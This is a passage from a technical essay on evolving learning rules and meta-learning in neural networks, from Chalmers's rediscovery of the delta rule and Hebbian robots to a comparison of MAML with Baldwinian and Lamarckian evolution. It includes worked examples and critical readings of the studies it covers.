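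Other errors may do no harm. In one of the three worlds, an action adds 0, 1, 2 or 3 to the number of the state, starting again from 0 after 15. A state is worth 1 if its number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and less otherwise. It follows that an agent can reach a state worth 1 from any state in a single move, then stay there for the rest of its life by adding 0. Once it has settled, its ratings of most other states hardly matter, so there is little selection pressure to correct them.

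In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg argue that the best reward for a limited learner to inherit can differ from fitness, because the reward has to make up for what the learner can't do.

Ackley and Littman's agents learn only from the change in their rating from one step to the next. Suppose the rating measured only energy, and the nearest plant were four squares away. Each of the first three moves towards the plant uses 0.3 units of energy, so the rating falls and the algorithm makes those moves less likely. Only the fourth move, onto the plant, raises the rating. A rating that also rises as plants get closer reinforces the first three moves, even though the agent gains no energy until it eats. A learner that could connect a meal with the moves that led to it would not need this help.

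A more recent experiment compared evolved evaluations with learned ones. In *Reinforcement learning beyond the Bellman equation*, Leite, Candadai and Izquierdo evolved critics, which are networks that rate an action in a given situation. Each critic trained another network, the actor, to balance a pendulum upright. The critic stayed fixed while the actor learned, and the actor received no other reward. Selection kept the 8 critics out of 160 whose actors did best after 50 training episodes. For comparison, the researchers also trained critics with a standard algorithm that uses task rewards to predict each action's total future reward.

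Across 20 runs of each method, both the conventional and the evolved critics trained actors that could do the task. The conventional critics were all similar, while the evolved ones differed from them and from one another. Yet the evolved critics gave the actors much the same training signal.

The way the actor learns explains how this is possible. It adjusts its action $a$ in whatever direction raises the critic's rating $Q(s,a)$ in situation $s$. If some other function $h(s)$ is added to the rating, then

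$$\nabla_a\big[Q(s,a)+h(s)\big] = \nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

and the actor learns exactly the same thing. A critic can therefore be wildly wrong about how good a situation is and still train an actor well, as long as it is right about which way to change the action. Conventional training penalises such a critic for its wrong predictions, whereas selection sees only the actor's score.

The evolved critics suited the actors they had evolved with. Leite and colleagues tested evolved and conventional critics on new actors, in a task where the best achievable score was around −130. After 50 episodes, actors of the original size averaged −260 with the evolved critics and −339 with the conventional ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Much smaller actors did significantly worse with the evolved critics, averaging −962 against −702. Training the small actors for 5,000 episodes closed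 most of that gap, so the evolved critics could train an unfamiliar learner, but more slowly.

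## Evolving the learning rule itself

Ackley and Littman's agents inherited the rating that decided whether a move counted as a success, but the programmers wrote the formula for updating the network's weights after a success. In *The Evolution of Learning*, Chalmers (1990) put the formula itself into the genotype. He began with random formulas, under which networks learned essentially nothing, and bred from the ones whose networks learned best. Some of his runs ended with the delta rule, which engineers had known since 1960. Rules selected on more tasks were generally better at learning new ones.

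### A learning rule in 35 bits

Chalmers's networks have one output unit, two to seven inputs, and a bias input that is always on and lets the unit learn a threshold. The output $o$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the weighted sum of the inputs. To change a connection's weight, a rule can use four quantities: the weight $w$ itself, the input's activity $a$, the output $o$, and the correct output $t$. The genotype sets how much each of them, and each product of two of them, contributes:

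$$\Delta w = k_0(k_1w + k_2a + k_3o + k_4t + k_5wa + k_6wo + k_7wt + k_8ao + k_9at + k_{10}ot)$$

Every connection in the network uses the same formula, which is encoded in 35 bits. Five bits give the scale $k_0$, which is 0 or a power of two from 1/256 to 64, with either sign. Each of the other ten coefficients takes three bits and can be 0, ±1, ±2 or ±4. The bits don't encode the network's weights, which start at random values between −1 and 1, so a rule has to work from whatever weights the network is given.

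A task is a list of input patterns with the correct output for each, such as 1 when the fifth input is on and 0 when it is off. Chalmers made 30 tasks that this kind of network can get right with suitable weights, and each run used 20 of them for selection. To score a rule on a task, the program creates a random network, goes through the patterns ten times while the rule adjusts the weights, and then measures the average error. Fitness is 100% minus that error, averaged over the 20 tasks. Chance performance is 50%.

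The population has 40 rules, which reproduce in proportion to their fitness. Crossover produces 80% of the offspring, each bit has a 1% chance of flipping, and the best rule always passes to the next generation. A run lasts 1,000 generations.

### Rediscovering the delta rule

The first rules all scored between 40% and 60%. The best rules from ten runs ended between 79% and 98%, with a mean of 92%. In the second run, the winner had $k_0=-2$, $k_8=2$, $k_9=-2$ and zeros everywhere else, so the formula shrinks to

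$$\Delta w = -2(2ao - 2at) = 4a(t-o)$$

This is the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. It has the same form as the rule that trained Keesing and Stork's letter networks, except that the output can take any value between 0 and 1.

Suppose the correct output is 1 and a network has the weights in the table below. The active inputs add up to 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, which gives an output of 0.40, so $t-o$ is 0.60.

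| Input | Activity | Weight before | Change | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.4 | +2.39 | 2.79 |
| Second | 0 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Bias | 1 | −0.8 | +2.39 | 1.59 |

The active inputs now add up to 4.39 and the output is 0.99. The second weight doesn't change because its input was off. Another run evolved the same rule with a step size of 1 instead of 4. In this example, that version would have raised the output only to 0.69. It scored 89.6%, compared with 98.0% for the version with the larger step, because ten passes through the patterns are too few for the slower rule to finish learning.

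Chalmers estimates that about 20% of his runs found the delta rule. He knew the rule beforehand and made sure the formula could express it, and he accepts that critics might object. The objection is fair, but random sampling alone would rarely have found the rule. About 23,000 of the 34 billion possible genotypes encode the delta rule at some step size. A random draw of 40,000 genotypes, the most one run can score, would include one of them about 3% of the time (calculated from these figures).

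Three of the ten runs ended with a different rule:

$$\Delta w = \tfrac{1}{4}(4t - a - 2o - 2ao + 4at - 2ot)$$

When an input is on, this rule raises its weight if the correct output is 1 and lowers it if the correct output is 0, with bigger changes when the actual output is further from the correct one. But the rule still changes the weight by a quarter when the output is exactly right, and it also changes the weights of inputs that are off. It still scored 93 to 94%. A search like this can get stuck on a good rule that isn't the best one.

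### One task or twenty

To check whether the rules suited only the 20 tasks used for selection, Chalmers tested each run's best rule on the 10 tasks he had left out. The rules averaged 91.9% on these, compared with 92.3% on the original 20.

Chalmers then varied the number of tasks used for selection between 1 and 20, with ten runs for each number he tried. Fitness on those tasks stayed around 90%. Rules selected on a single task averaged 89.7% on that task but 53% on new ones, barely above chance. Fitness on unseen tasks rose as he added tasks, and with about ten it was nearly as high as fitness on the tasks used for selection.

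A learning rule could suit one task by storing a bias towards one answer, even though it applies the same formula to every connection and can't store a separate weight for each. In one of Chalmers's tasks, the network has to recognise a single pattern out of 12, so the correct output is 0 for the other 11. As a made-up example, the rule $\Delta w = -a$ weakens every active connection without using the correct output. The network would soon output 0 for everything and score about 92% on this task, but about 49% on the seven other tasks that Chalmers prints (both figures are calculated).

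With 20 tasks, a fixed answer is right only about half the time. In every task $t$ is the correct output, so a rule that moves $o$ towards $t$ does well on all of them, and will do equally well on a similar task that selection never used. Success on new tasks did not raise a rule's fitness, because the program scored the rules only on the tasks in the run.

Chalmers thinks the one-task rules are better described as the development of an innate capacity than as learning. Networks with these rules perform at chance at birth, but their genotype contains information about the task, which a predictable series of events then brings out. Poor performance at birth is therefore weak evidence that an individual gets its skill from experience.

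*Nurturing as Safe Exploration Promotes the Evolution of Generalized Supervised Learning* (Hoke, 2017) repeated the experiment with 30 runs for each number of tasks and found the same trend. It also scored some populations on their average performance during learning, so poor performance early on lowered their scores. The rules that evolved in those populations produced faster learning but no better final performance.

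Hoke then let the genotype specify starting weights as well, with a separate set for each task. As the number of tasks grew, performance at birth fell and learning contributed more, as Hoke had predicted from the number of genes involved. A task with five inputs needs six weights of three bits each, so 20 such tasks need 360 bits, while the learning rule needs 35 for any number of tasks. When mistakes during learning reduced fitness, selection produced better starting weights and worse general rules. Chalmers's result therefore holds when evolution can also encode solutions in the starting weights. Hoke's set-up made such innate solutions easier to evolve, because a network never had to identify its task.

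### Robots with Hebbian rules

Chalmers's networks received the correct answer after every pattern, but a robot moving around a room usually receives no correct answers. Dario Floreano and Joseba Urzelai instead used Hebbian rules, which need neither a correct answer nor a reward. A Hebbian rule changes the connection between two units according to their activity. In its simplest form, it strengthens the connection when both units are active together.

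In *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness* (2000), Floreano and Urzelai gave a small wheeled robot a two-stage task. The robot has to drive over a black patch at one end of an arena to switch on a lamp at the other end, then go and stay under the lamp. Its fitness is the share of its 50-second life it spends under the lit lamp. The robot's network has 12 units and 144 connections, and the genotype has five bits for each unit. One bit sets the sign of the unit's outgoing signals, two choose one of four Hebbian rules for its incoming connections, and two set the learning rate. The weights start small and random and can change every tenth of a second.

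*Evolution of Adaptive Synapses* (Urzelai and Floreano, 2001) compared these robots with others whose weights were set directly by selection and stayed fixed for life. The best robots averaged about 0.6 with Hebbian rules and 0.5 with fixed weights, over ten simulated runs of each kind. (A person steering the robot by hand gets about 0.75.) The Hebbian populations also took only 40 generations to reach a level that took the others more than 100. Some of this advantage may come from their shorter genotype, which had 60 bits instead of 720, but fixed weights don't work with a genotype that short. Robots scored zero when every connection into a unit had to have the same fixed strength.

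The robots' changing weights seem to work partly as a short-term memory of which stage the robot has reached, which is hardly learning in the ordinary sense. When Urzelai and Floreano froze the weights of one of the best robots at their average values, it never completed the task. When they froze them at the moment the lamp came on, the robot no longer headed for the black stripe that marks the switch, although it had done so earlier. Urzelai and Floreano note that the robot doesn't necessarily retain these behaviours.

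They also argue that skills can't become inborn in such robots, because the genotype contains no weights. This seems too strong, since Chalmers's one-task rules contained no weights either. The robot also developed an attraction to light before it saw the lamp on, without any reward signal for light. Its sensors were already picking up ordinary room light, but the tendency to approach light must have come from the inherited signs and rules.

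The rules seemed to make robots less dependent on the surroundings they had evolved in. Urzelai and Floreano report that the Hebbian robots adapted to altered sensory conditions, rearranged arenas and a different robot body. The laboratory's own summary, EPFL's *Evolution of Adaptation Rules*, describes an earlier navigation experiment in which robots with evolved rules found a suitable strategy in a completely different environment, where robots with fixed weights did badly.

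### A separate rule for every connection

Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, took this approach to much larger networks. They gave every connection its own rule:

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(Axy + Bx + Cy + D)$$

Here $x$ is the activity of the sending unit, $y$ is the activity of the receiving unit, and selection sets the other five numbers separately for each connection. The agent starts each life with new random weights and receives no reward during it. The search is an evolution strategy, which scores many slightly altered copies of one genotype and moves that genotype towards the alterations that scored well.

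In a simulated car race, the best evolved rules scored 872 on average over 100 random tracks, and the best fixed weights scored 711. Najarro and Risi also evolved controllers for a four-legged robot, selecting them on two bodies, one intact and one with a damaged right front leg. They then tested the controllers on a robot with a damaged left front leg. The table shows the average distances the best robots walked.

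| Body | Used for selection | Hebbian rules | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | Yes | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Right front leg damaged | Yes | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Left front leg damaged | No | 452 | 68 |

The fixed weights did better than the Hebbian networks on both familiar bodies but were nearly useless on the new one. No run with fixed weights produced a robot that could handle the new damage. However, the figures are for the best robots from a single run, and performance on the new body varied widely among the Hebbian networks. Najarro and Risi suspect that reliable generalisation would need selection on many kinds of damage. Chalmers's experiment supports this, since two tasks were far too few to produce a general rule there.

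The weights took only 30 to 80 steps to go from random to effective, and they recovered within a few steps after the experimenters set a third of them to zero. But the robot didn't necessarily work out how to walk from experience. Its network has 12,288 connections, each with five inherited coefficients, for a total of 61,440. If a connection's rule has only the $D$ term and adds 0.01 at each step, it adds 0.5 in 50 steps, whatever the robot senses. The random starting weight is at most 0.1, so it has little effect on the result. Rules of this kind could build much the same network in every life. The evolved rules must do more than that, because the weights had to suit bodies that fixed weights couldn't handle, but the random start doesn't show how much of the final network was inherited.

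One remedy is to have fewer rules than connections. *Why Evolve When You Can Adapt?* (2025) describes how Pedersen and Risi did this in 2021 by starting with one rule per connection and merging similar rules during evolution. In their paper's title, they describe this as "increasing generalization by decreasing the number of rules". One would expect fewer rules to generalize better if a large set has room to store a solution to the tasks used for selection.

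### Acquiring a task that selection never used

Miconi (2023), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, brought back feedback during life and tested evolved networks on a task withheld from selection. In each trial, the network receives two signals in succession, each 0 or 1, and then answers 0 or 1. Miconi used 14 of the 16 possible tasks of this form for selection. He withheld the task of reporting whether the two signals are the same, along with the version in which the correct answers are reversed. A life consists of 400 trials of one task, and fitness depends on the errors in the last 100.

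Miconi wrote the learning rule by hand. It randomly disturbs the activity of some units and then uses the reward to strengthen or weaken the connections involved. Selection acts on the starting weights and on how readily each connection changes, so his experiment lies between evolving a starting network and evolving a rule.

Before evolution, networks with this hand-written rule learned very little. After 1,000 generations, they could learn the withheld task within a single lifetime. When the weights were fixed during each lifetime, evolution failed even on the tasks used for selection.

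Selection on 14 related tasks had apparently prepared the networks in part for the new one. Miconi could tell from their activity whether the two signals matched, even though none of those 14 tasks had required that answer. Learning made this activity steadier around the time of the response. Miconi accepts that tasks this simple are closer to "learning to memorize" than to learning in general.

### Does the rule need to evolve?

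Selection may not need to act on the learning rule at all. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) uses standard rules, makes their changes depend on reward, and leaves selection to find the wiring. Its results suggest that evolved wiring can make good use of simple rules. The paper cites a 2003 finding by Kenneth Stanley and colleagues that evolving fixed networks with feedback connections worked better than evolving local learning rules. Such a network can adapt through changes in its activity while its weights stay the same. The 2026 paper attributes the earlier result to the rules' lack of reward, which is plausible because a purely Hebbian rule cannot distinguish a useful correlation from a harmful one.

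When selection does set the rule, the result can depend heavily on the task. In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026), evolution mostly produced anti-Hebbian learning, which weakens connections between units that are active together, but with different settings for balancing a pole and for swinging up a jointed arm. The pole task was so easy that every population reached the top score within two generations, so only the arm task could show whether the rule helped. These task-specific settings look more like the results of Chalmers's experiments with few tasks than those with many.

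How much selection leaves to experience also depends on the feedback the learner gets during its life. Najarro and Risi's robot gets no signal that walking in one particular direction is good, so that goal has to come from the inherited rules. A network with the delta rule gets its goal from the training signal. In the worked example, a correct output of 1 moved the network's output from 0.40 to 0.99. If the correct output had been 0, the same rule would have moved it to 0.03. The genotype contains neither answer and only makes the network follow the training signal, so the network would learn a wrong answer just as readily.

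## Evolved starting points compared with gradient-based meta-learning

Meta-learning means optimising a learner over many tasks so that it learns new ones of the same kind quickly. One way to do this is to evolve a starting point that suits many tasks. Another is to calculate how each initial weight should change to make later learning work better. Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues at DeepMind tried both methods on the same problem in *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (2018). They wanted to demonstrate the Baldwin effect on harder tasks than Hinton and Nowlan's, whose result two reanalyses had called into question. They chose tasks that change from one life to the next, so that selection could not simply build the answer into the starting point.

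### Differentiating through the learning steps

The method that calculates the change is MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning. It comes from *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017), by Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine. Its inner loop is ordinary training. On each task $T$, the network starts from weights $\theta$ and takes a step that reduces its error $L_T$:

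$$\theta_T' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L_T(\theta)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The outer loop looks for the $\theta$ that gives the lowest error after this step, averaged over the tasks:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[L_T(\theta_T')\big]$$

A Baldwinian search has the same aim, but MAML calculates how the error after learning depends on each initial weight, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it. Since the learning step already contains a gradient, this involves "a gradient through a gradient". For a single weight, the chain rule gives

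$$\frac{d}{d\theta}L_T(\theta_T') = \left(1-\alpha\,\frac{d^2L_T}{d\theta^2}(\theta)\right)\frac{dL_T}{d\theta}(\theta_T')$$

The factor in the large brackets measures how much a change in the starting weight still matters after the learning step.

Suppose two tasks on the number line have errors $\tfrac12(\theta-4)^2$ and $\tfrac14(\theta-10)^2$, and the learning rate is 1. A step on the first task lands on 4 from any start, so that task's factor is 0 and it doesn't affect where the start should be. A step on the second task covers only half the distance to 10. Ordinary training on both tasks together would settle at 6, from which one step solves the first task but only reaches 8 on the second. MAML moves the start to 10, where the second task is already solved and one step solves the first.

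If the learner takes several steps, the formula has a factor for each one, and the program has to calculate back through all of them. Fernando and colleagues write that this becomes intractable after a limited number of steps. Every part of the learning process also has to be differentiable.

### Selecting on the score alone

The Baldwinian algorithm avoids these calculations. It creates a batch of individuals, each with its own initial weights and learning rate, and gives each one a sample of tasks. For each task, the individual starts from its inherited weights, trains for a fixed number of steps, and receives a score. The program adds up the scores, discards the trained weights, and uses the totals to produce the next generation. In the two-task example, the algorithm would only need to find that a start at 10 ends with less error than a start at 6.

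Because the program never backpropagates through the learning steps, there can be as many steps as the computing budget allows. The genotype can include on/off switches and other things that MAML can't adjust, and the score can be any number the program can compute. Fernando and colleagues also evolved settings such as the learning rate, which they say are notoriously unstable to adjust with second-order gradients.

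Evolutionary search gets only one fitness score from each individual's lifetime, while MAML computes a gradient that gives the direction in which to adjust every weight. Where that gradient can be computed, MAML should therefore learn more from the same experience. Fernando and colleagues accept that MAML is more data-efficient in simple cases, and claim only that the Baldwinian method is more general.

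### Fitting a sine wave in five steps

The direct comparison between evolved starting points and gradient-based meta-learning used one problem, taken from the MAML paper. In each life, a small network has to reproduce a sine wave from 10 of its points. The wave's height varies between 0.1 and 5, and its phase (how far it is shifted sideways) varies over half a cycle. The network takes five gradient steps, and its fitness depends on its error on 10 other points of the same wave. Each generation used 25 waves, the same for every individual.

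Fernando and colleagues tried two kinds of evolutionary search, a genetic algorithm with 100 individuals and an evolution strategy with 25. Both reached errors comparable to MAML's, though this comparison counts data and not computation. All the individuals trained on the same waves, so a generation used no more data than one MAML update, but the genetic algorithm took 12,500 gradient steps per generation (100 individuals × 25 waves × 5 steps).

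After 20,000 generations, the evolution strategy had also produced a network whose output before learning was a sine wave. Five learning steps were enough to adjust that wave towards the one required in a particular lifetime.

By itself, that sine wave is weaker evidence than it may seem. The average of all the waves in the task is also a sine wave, with a height of about 1.6 (calculated from the ranges above), so selection for the best inborn guess would produce one even if the network never learned. But a network that has learned the average isn't necessarily easy to retrain. A network pretrained on many sine waves in the ordinary way adapted more slowly than the evolved ones, so the evolved weights must have included more than a good first guess. Presumably selection had arranged them so that a few small changes could alter the wave's height and phase.

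### A cheetah that has to run either way

The other tasks used a simulated cheetah that moved in a vertical plane. Its network chose one of 12 actions at each moment, each a set of seven motor torques. The genotype contained the initial weights, the table of torques and several settings of the learning algorithm. The cheetah learned by a standard reinforcement-learning method that uses reward to estimate how the weights should change. Fernando and colleagues compared Baldwinian inheritance with Lamarckian inheritance and with evolution without learning, but didn't run MAML on these tasks.

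Each life had 10 episodes of 30 simulated seconds, with time for 75 gradient steps per episode. In the goal-direction task, agents were rewarded for running forwards in one episode and backwards in the next. Fitness was the total reward, so time spent running the wrong way lowered it. Baldwinian agents returned to their inherited weights before every episode, while Lamarckian agents kept their learned weights from one episode to the next and passed the final ones to their offspring.

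Baldwinian agents learned to run in whichever direction the episode required. Lamarckian agents ran only backwards and scored worst, below even the agents that didn't learn. The evolved settings also went in opposite directions:

| Setting | Baldwinian inheritance | Lamarckian inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | About 0.005 to 0.01 | 0.00001, the minimum |
| Discount (weight on later rewards) | 0.92, the lowest allowed | 0.9999, the highest allowed |
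| Bonus for varied actions | Rose to 0.1 | Little selection either way |

A Baldwinian agent has to find the right direction ten times, within 75 steps each time, so it needs to learn fast. With a discount of 0.92, a reward about eight time steps away counts half as much as an immediate one, so the agent learns mostly from what happens right after an action. A Lamarckian agent starts each episode with weights it has just trained for the opposite direction. Fast learning would keep erasing skills it already had, and selection reduced the learning rate until the agents hardly learned.

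This result comes from only five evolutionary runs: two Baldwinian, two Lamarckian and one without learning. The two Baldwinian runs also differed in design, because only one evolved switches that determined which weights could change. The broad contrast fits what each kind of agent had to do, but the finer ranking of individual runs is not very reliable. For example, Lamarckian agents with almost no learning did clearly worse than agents with none, which is odd and may be due to chance.

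### Targets that rise step by step

In the goal-velocity task, the cheetah had to run at a target speed that rose by 0.2 in each episode, within a range from 0 to 2. Lamarckian inheritance now did best, followed by Baldwinian inheritance and then evolution without learning. Fernando and colleagues explain that the speed an agent had just learned was a good starting point for the next target, while a Baldwinian agent had to speed up from its birth state every time.

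But the Lamarckian agents differed from the Baldwinian ones in two ways: they carried their learning from episode to episode within a life, and they also passed it on. Take ten targets from 0.2 to 2.0, and suppose that every agent reaches its target by the end of an episode. The calculated average change in speed per episode is then as follows:

| Agent | Best speed at birth | Average change needed |
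|---|---|---|
| Goes back to its birth state before every episode | 1.1 | 0.50 |
| Never goes back, and passes on its final state | Inherits 2.0 | 0.36 |
| Goes back only at birth | 0.2 | 0.18 |

Carrying learning over within a life makes nine of the ten changes small. Inheriting that learning is a handicap, because the parent finished at the highest speed and the child must start at the lowest. So the experiment seems better evidence for not resetting a learner between similar tasks than for Lamarckian inheritance. Fernando and colleagues didn't test the third kind of agent, which does best by this calculation.

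The order of the targets also matters. If the same ten targets came in random order, an agent that never reset would have to change its speed by about 0.73 on average, more than an agent that restarted from 1.1 each time would.

### Why learning was not replaced

In Hinton and Nowlan's model, every ? that became a 1 brought the individual closer to being born with the answer. No genotype could provide an inborn answer for all the sine waves. A network that never learned could do no better than output the average wave, which would leave about 69% of the squared error of a flat line at zero (calculated over whole cycles). Similarly, a cheetah that always runs backwards runs the wrong way in half its episodes. Fernando and colleagues conclude that assimilation could not be complete, because an entirely inborn behaviour "can never achieve high fitness by construction."

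Selection can still specify what the tasks have in common. The answer to every sine task is a smooth wave, and running in either direction requires legs that push against the ground. A learner born with these shared features can use its few steps to learn what varies from life to life. The genotype therefore acquires biases that help learning, but learning remains necessary, and in the direction task the learning rate even went up.

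No learned behaviour became genetically fixed, so the result would fail Fontanari and Santos's strict test for the Baldwin effect, but learning did change which genotypes selection favoured.

### Physics solvers with an inherited first half

Wong, Ooi and colleagues (2023) built this division of labour into the network. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, they evolved networks that solve the differential equations of physics, such as those for the spread of heat. To train such a network, a program inserts the network's output into the equation at many points and adjusts the network to reduce the mismatch. Normally, a network trained for one equation and one set of starting conditions has to train again if either changes.

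In their design, the output is a weighted sum of features that the hidden layers compute from position $x$ and time $t$:

$$u(x,t)=\sum_j w_j\,f_j(x,t)$$

Selection shapes the features, and lifetime learning sets only the weights $w_j$. If the equation is linear, finding the best $w_j$ is a least-squares problem, which a computer can solve in one step within milliseconds. Nonlinear equations take a few steps. The genotype contains a small set of numbers that define the probability distribution from which the program draws the hidden weights, along with a setting that keeps the $w_j$ small.

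The score combines the remaining mismatch with the error against known solutions. Selection can therefore use these solutions to the training problems, but the learner uses only the equation, so it can work on a new problem whose solution is unknown.

Wong and colleagues report that on one family of equations describing substances that diffuse and react, their networks were 70 times as accurate as gradient-based meta-learning and took 1/700 of the time. They argue that MAML suits their networks poorly because it prepares a network for one or a few training steps, and these networks need many more.

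The two methods differ in how their networks learn as well as in how they search for a starting point. MAML's networks adjusted their weights by gradient descent, while the evolved ones solved for the last layer directly by least squares, which probably accounts for most of the difference in speed. A least-squares solution is differentiable, so one could also use gradients to find the features, which would allow a fairer test of evolution against gradient-based search.

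### When discarding what was learned pays

Fernando and colleagues conclude that Baldwinian inheritance is better when the tasks are broad or change quickly, and Lamarckian inheritance when they are narrow. The number line makes this more exact. Let the targets have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between a parent's target and its child's. If parents reach their targets and pass on the result, the average squared distance that a child has to cover is

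$$2(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2$$

The average squared distance to the target from the best fixed start, which is the average target, is $\sigma^2$. Passing on what was learned therefore helps only if $\rho$ is above one half. With the earlier targets of 4 and 10, the squared distance from the best fixed start is always 9. A child that inherits its parent's learned state starts at an average squared distance of 18 if the target is random, and 36 if it switches every generation.

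*Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen, 2026) tested cases of this kind with simulated soft robots. Evolution shaped the robots' bodies, and each robot learned to control its body over 50 trials. Offspring inherited the controller their parent had learned in one condition, while inheritance was Baldwinian in the other. Every setting had 20 runs of 100 generations.

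On rough ground that changed between generations, inheriting the learned controller worked better than Baldwinian inheritance, however much the ground changed. A gait that works on one rough surface mostly works on another, so the ideal controller varied little. On flat ground where the required direction switched every generation, Baldwinian inheritance worked better. A controller that cannot sense the required direction loses in one generation exactly the distance it gained in the one before.

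The researchers then gave the robots a sensor that indicated the required direction. Inheriting the learned controller now had a clear advantage. A single controller could use the sensor to move either way, so the best controller to inherit stayed the same even though the required direction still switched.

The formula also assumes that selection has already found the best fixed start, which it seems not to have done in these runs. The controllers that robots inherited in the Baldwinian condition scored about zero before learning, with or without the sensor. Zero may be the best possible average without the sensor, but a controller good for both directions was available with it, and Baldwinian inheritance still gained nothing from the sensor. To find such a controller, mutation would have had to set 321 numbers while the bodies were also changing. Lamarckian inheritance may often do better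 simply because it supplies a usable start within a few generations.

In *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity*, passing on the networks' weight changes from each trial gave much the same learning curves and final scores as discarding them. Any differences were within the variation between runs. The paper attributes this to learning mainly helping within the trial. The changes may also have been small, since the lowest learning rate tested worked best in five of the nine combinations of learning rule and harder task.

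In *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology*, Wu, Li and Yu (2026) asked how much of the benefit of inherited learning comes from its content. Their simulated creatures live on a grid, where they rest, harvest or divide, and learn which action is most rewarding in each situation. A child inherits its parent's original preferences plus some of what the parent learned. The main experiments had no mutation, so a population that passed on nothing learned could not evolve and therefore cannot stand in for a Baldwinian one. The researchers instead compared learned changes with random changes of the same size, and allowed each population 512 changes. They counted a population as established once it occupied at least 95% of the grid at five successive checks.

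| Change passed to the child | Populations established | Mean time (sweeps of the grid) |
|---|---|---|
| What the parent learned | 20 of 20 | 2,290 |
| Same size in each situation, random preference between actions | 18 of 20 | 7,160 |
| Parent's change, shuffled over all situations | 2 of 20 | – |
| Random change over all situations | 0 of 20 | – |

The means count a failed run as 20,000 sweeps. Compared with the fairer control, the benefit of inherited learning was mainly speed. Inherited learning looks essential compared with the last two controls, but about a quarter of their change (measured in squares) was for situations that can never occur.

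Part of that benefit came from newborns not having to relearn. When Wu and colleagues erased newborns' preferences after the 512th change, only 6 of 20 populations became established. When they also made newborns learn four times as fast, all 20 did, almost as quickly as populations whose newborns kept their preferences. Populations that passed on nothing they had learned also became established in every run when the background death rate was a quarter of its usual level.

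The ranking could also reverse when inherited changes stopped. In one setting, where children received 65% of the parent's energy, inherited learning did better as long as it continued. When the researchers stopped all inherited changes after 1,024 events, only 5 of 20 populations with learned changes became established, compared with all 20 with random changes. In a closely related run, populations with learned changes reached the limit after about 134 sweeps, compared with 724 for those with random changes, because their better-adapted creatures reproduced faster at first. Selection therefore had much less time to act over the same number of changes.

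Discarding what was learned, as Baldwinian inheritance does, can help even when the task never changes. *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* compares Baldwinian and Lamarckian inheritance on two problems about networks of linked points. In the first, the program looks for the largest set of points with no links between them. Learning is a repair step that removes conflicting points from a candidate set until no two are linked. Baldwinian inheritance found larger sets than Lamarckian inheritance on five of the six collections of networks, by up to 11%. The second problem was to divide the points into two groups with as many links as possible between them, and there the two methods differed by less than 0.03%.

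The first result may be explained by the fact that the repair step only removes points. Lamarckian inheritance deletes those points from the genotype permanently, so mutation has to put them back. A Baldwinian genotype keeps them, and one of them can survive the next repair if mutation removes the point it conflicted with.

The paper also proves a more general advantage for Baldwinian inheritance on an artificial problem where, within each block of $k$ bits, small improvements lead away from the answer. As $k$ grows, the expected search time rises steeply with Lamarckian inheritance but does not rise with Baldwinian inheritance, apart from constant factors. The hiding effect is probably the reason. A Baldwinian genotype can drift freely among the starting points from which learning reaches the same wrong answer, until it arrives at one from which learning can reach a better answer. Lamarckian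 inheritance moves the genotype onto the wrong answer, so any escape by mutation has to start there.

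## Networks that start no better but learn faster

Fernando and colleagues' sine-wave networks had to fit a different wave in every life. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, gave their networks the same task in every generation, so selection could have produced networks that did the task well at birth. But after thousands of generations, the networks still did no better at birth than untrained ones. On one of the two tasks, though, they could learn in less than a tenth of the usual training time.

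The study first appeared as a preprint in May 2025. The journal eLife published it in August 2026 with two reviews and an assessment that the evidence was incomplete. The main problem is that something much simpler than selection might explain the result.

In the Baldwinian method, networks learn by gradient descent, the program scores them after training, and mutation adds a small random number to each starting weight. Midler and Vazquez compared this method with a plain genetic algorithm, in which networks do not learn, and with ordinary training from random weights.

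### Balancing a pole

In the first task, a network pushes a platform left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 1,000 time steps. Ordinary training and the plain genetic algorithm both reached 1,000 steps. Like the genetic algorithm, the Baldwinian method ran for 2,000 generations, with 100 practice episodes in each life. At birth, the resulting network kept the pole up for an average of 5.28 steps, compared with 6.88 for an untrained network, a difference that was not significant.

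Midler and Vazquez then looked for skill that the score might have missed. They gave the networks thousands of randomly chosen situations and recorded which way each network pushed. The evolved network agreed with the successful networks more often than when they shuffled the order of the situations. They take this as a sign of "latent learning".

Shuffling is a weak test of that. Suppose each network pushes right on one side of a straight boundary through the middle of all possible situations, and left on the other side. A network with a randomly placed boundary has an even chance of agreeing with a successful network more than half the time. With thousands of situations, even a slight excess is statistically significant, so nearly half of all untrained networks would pass. Comparing many separately evolved networks with many untrained ones would be more informative.

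The size of the pushes is no better as evidence. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the evolved network's distribution of push sizes was 0.04 away from that of the genetic algorithm's network and 0.41 away from an untrained network's. But the two successful networks were 0.13 apart, so similarity on this measure has little to do with skill. The evolved network and the genetic algorithm's network both went through 2,000 generations of mutation, which may be enough to spread out a network's outputs.

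### Broad categories before fine ones

In the second task, a network receives an item and has to produce its attributes. The items form a hierarchy, with plants and animals at the top, birds and fish below animals, and so on down to single items. Networks normally learn this hierarchy from the top down, separating plants from animals first, then birds from fish, and finally one bird from another.

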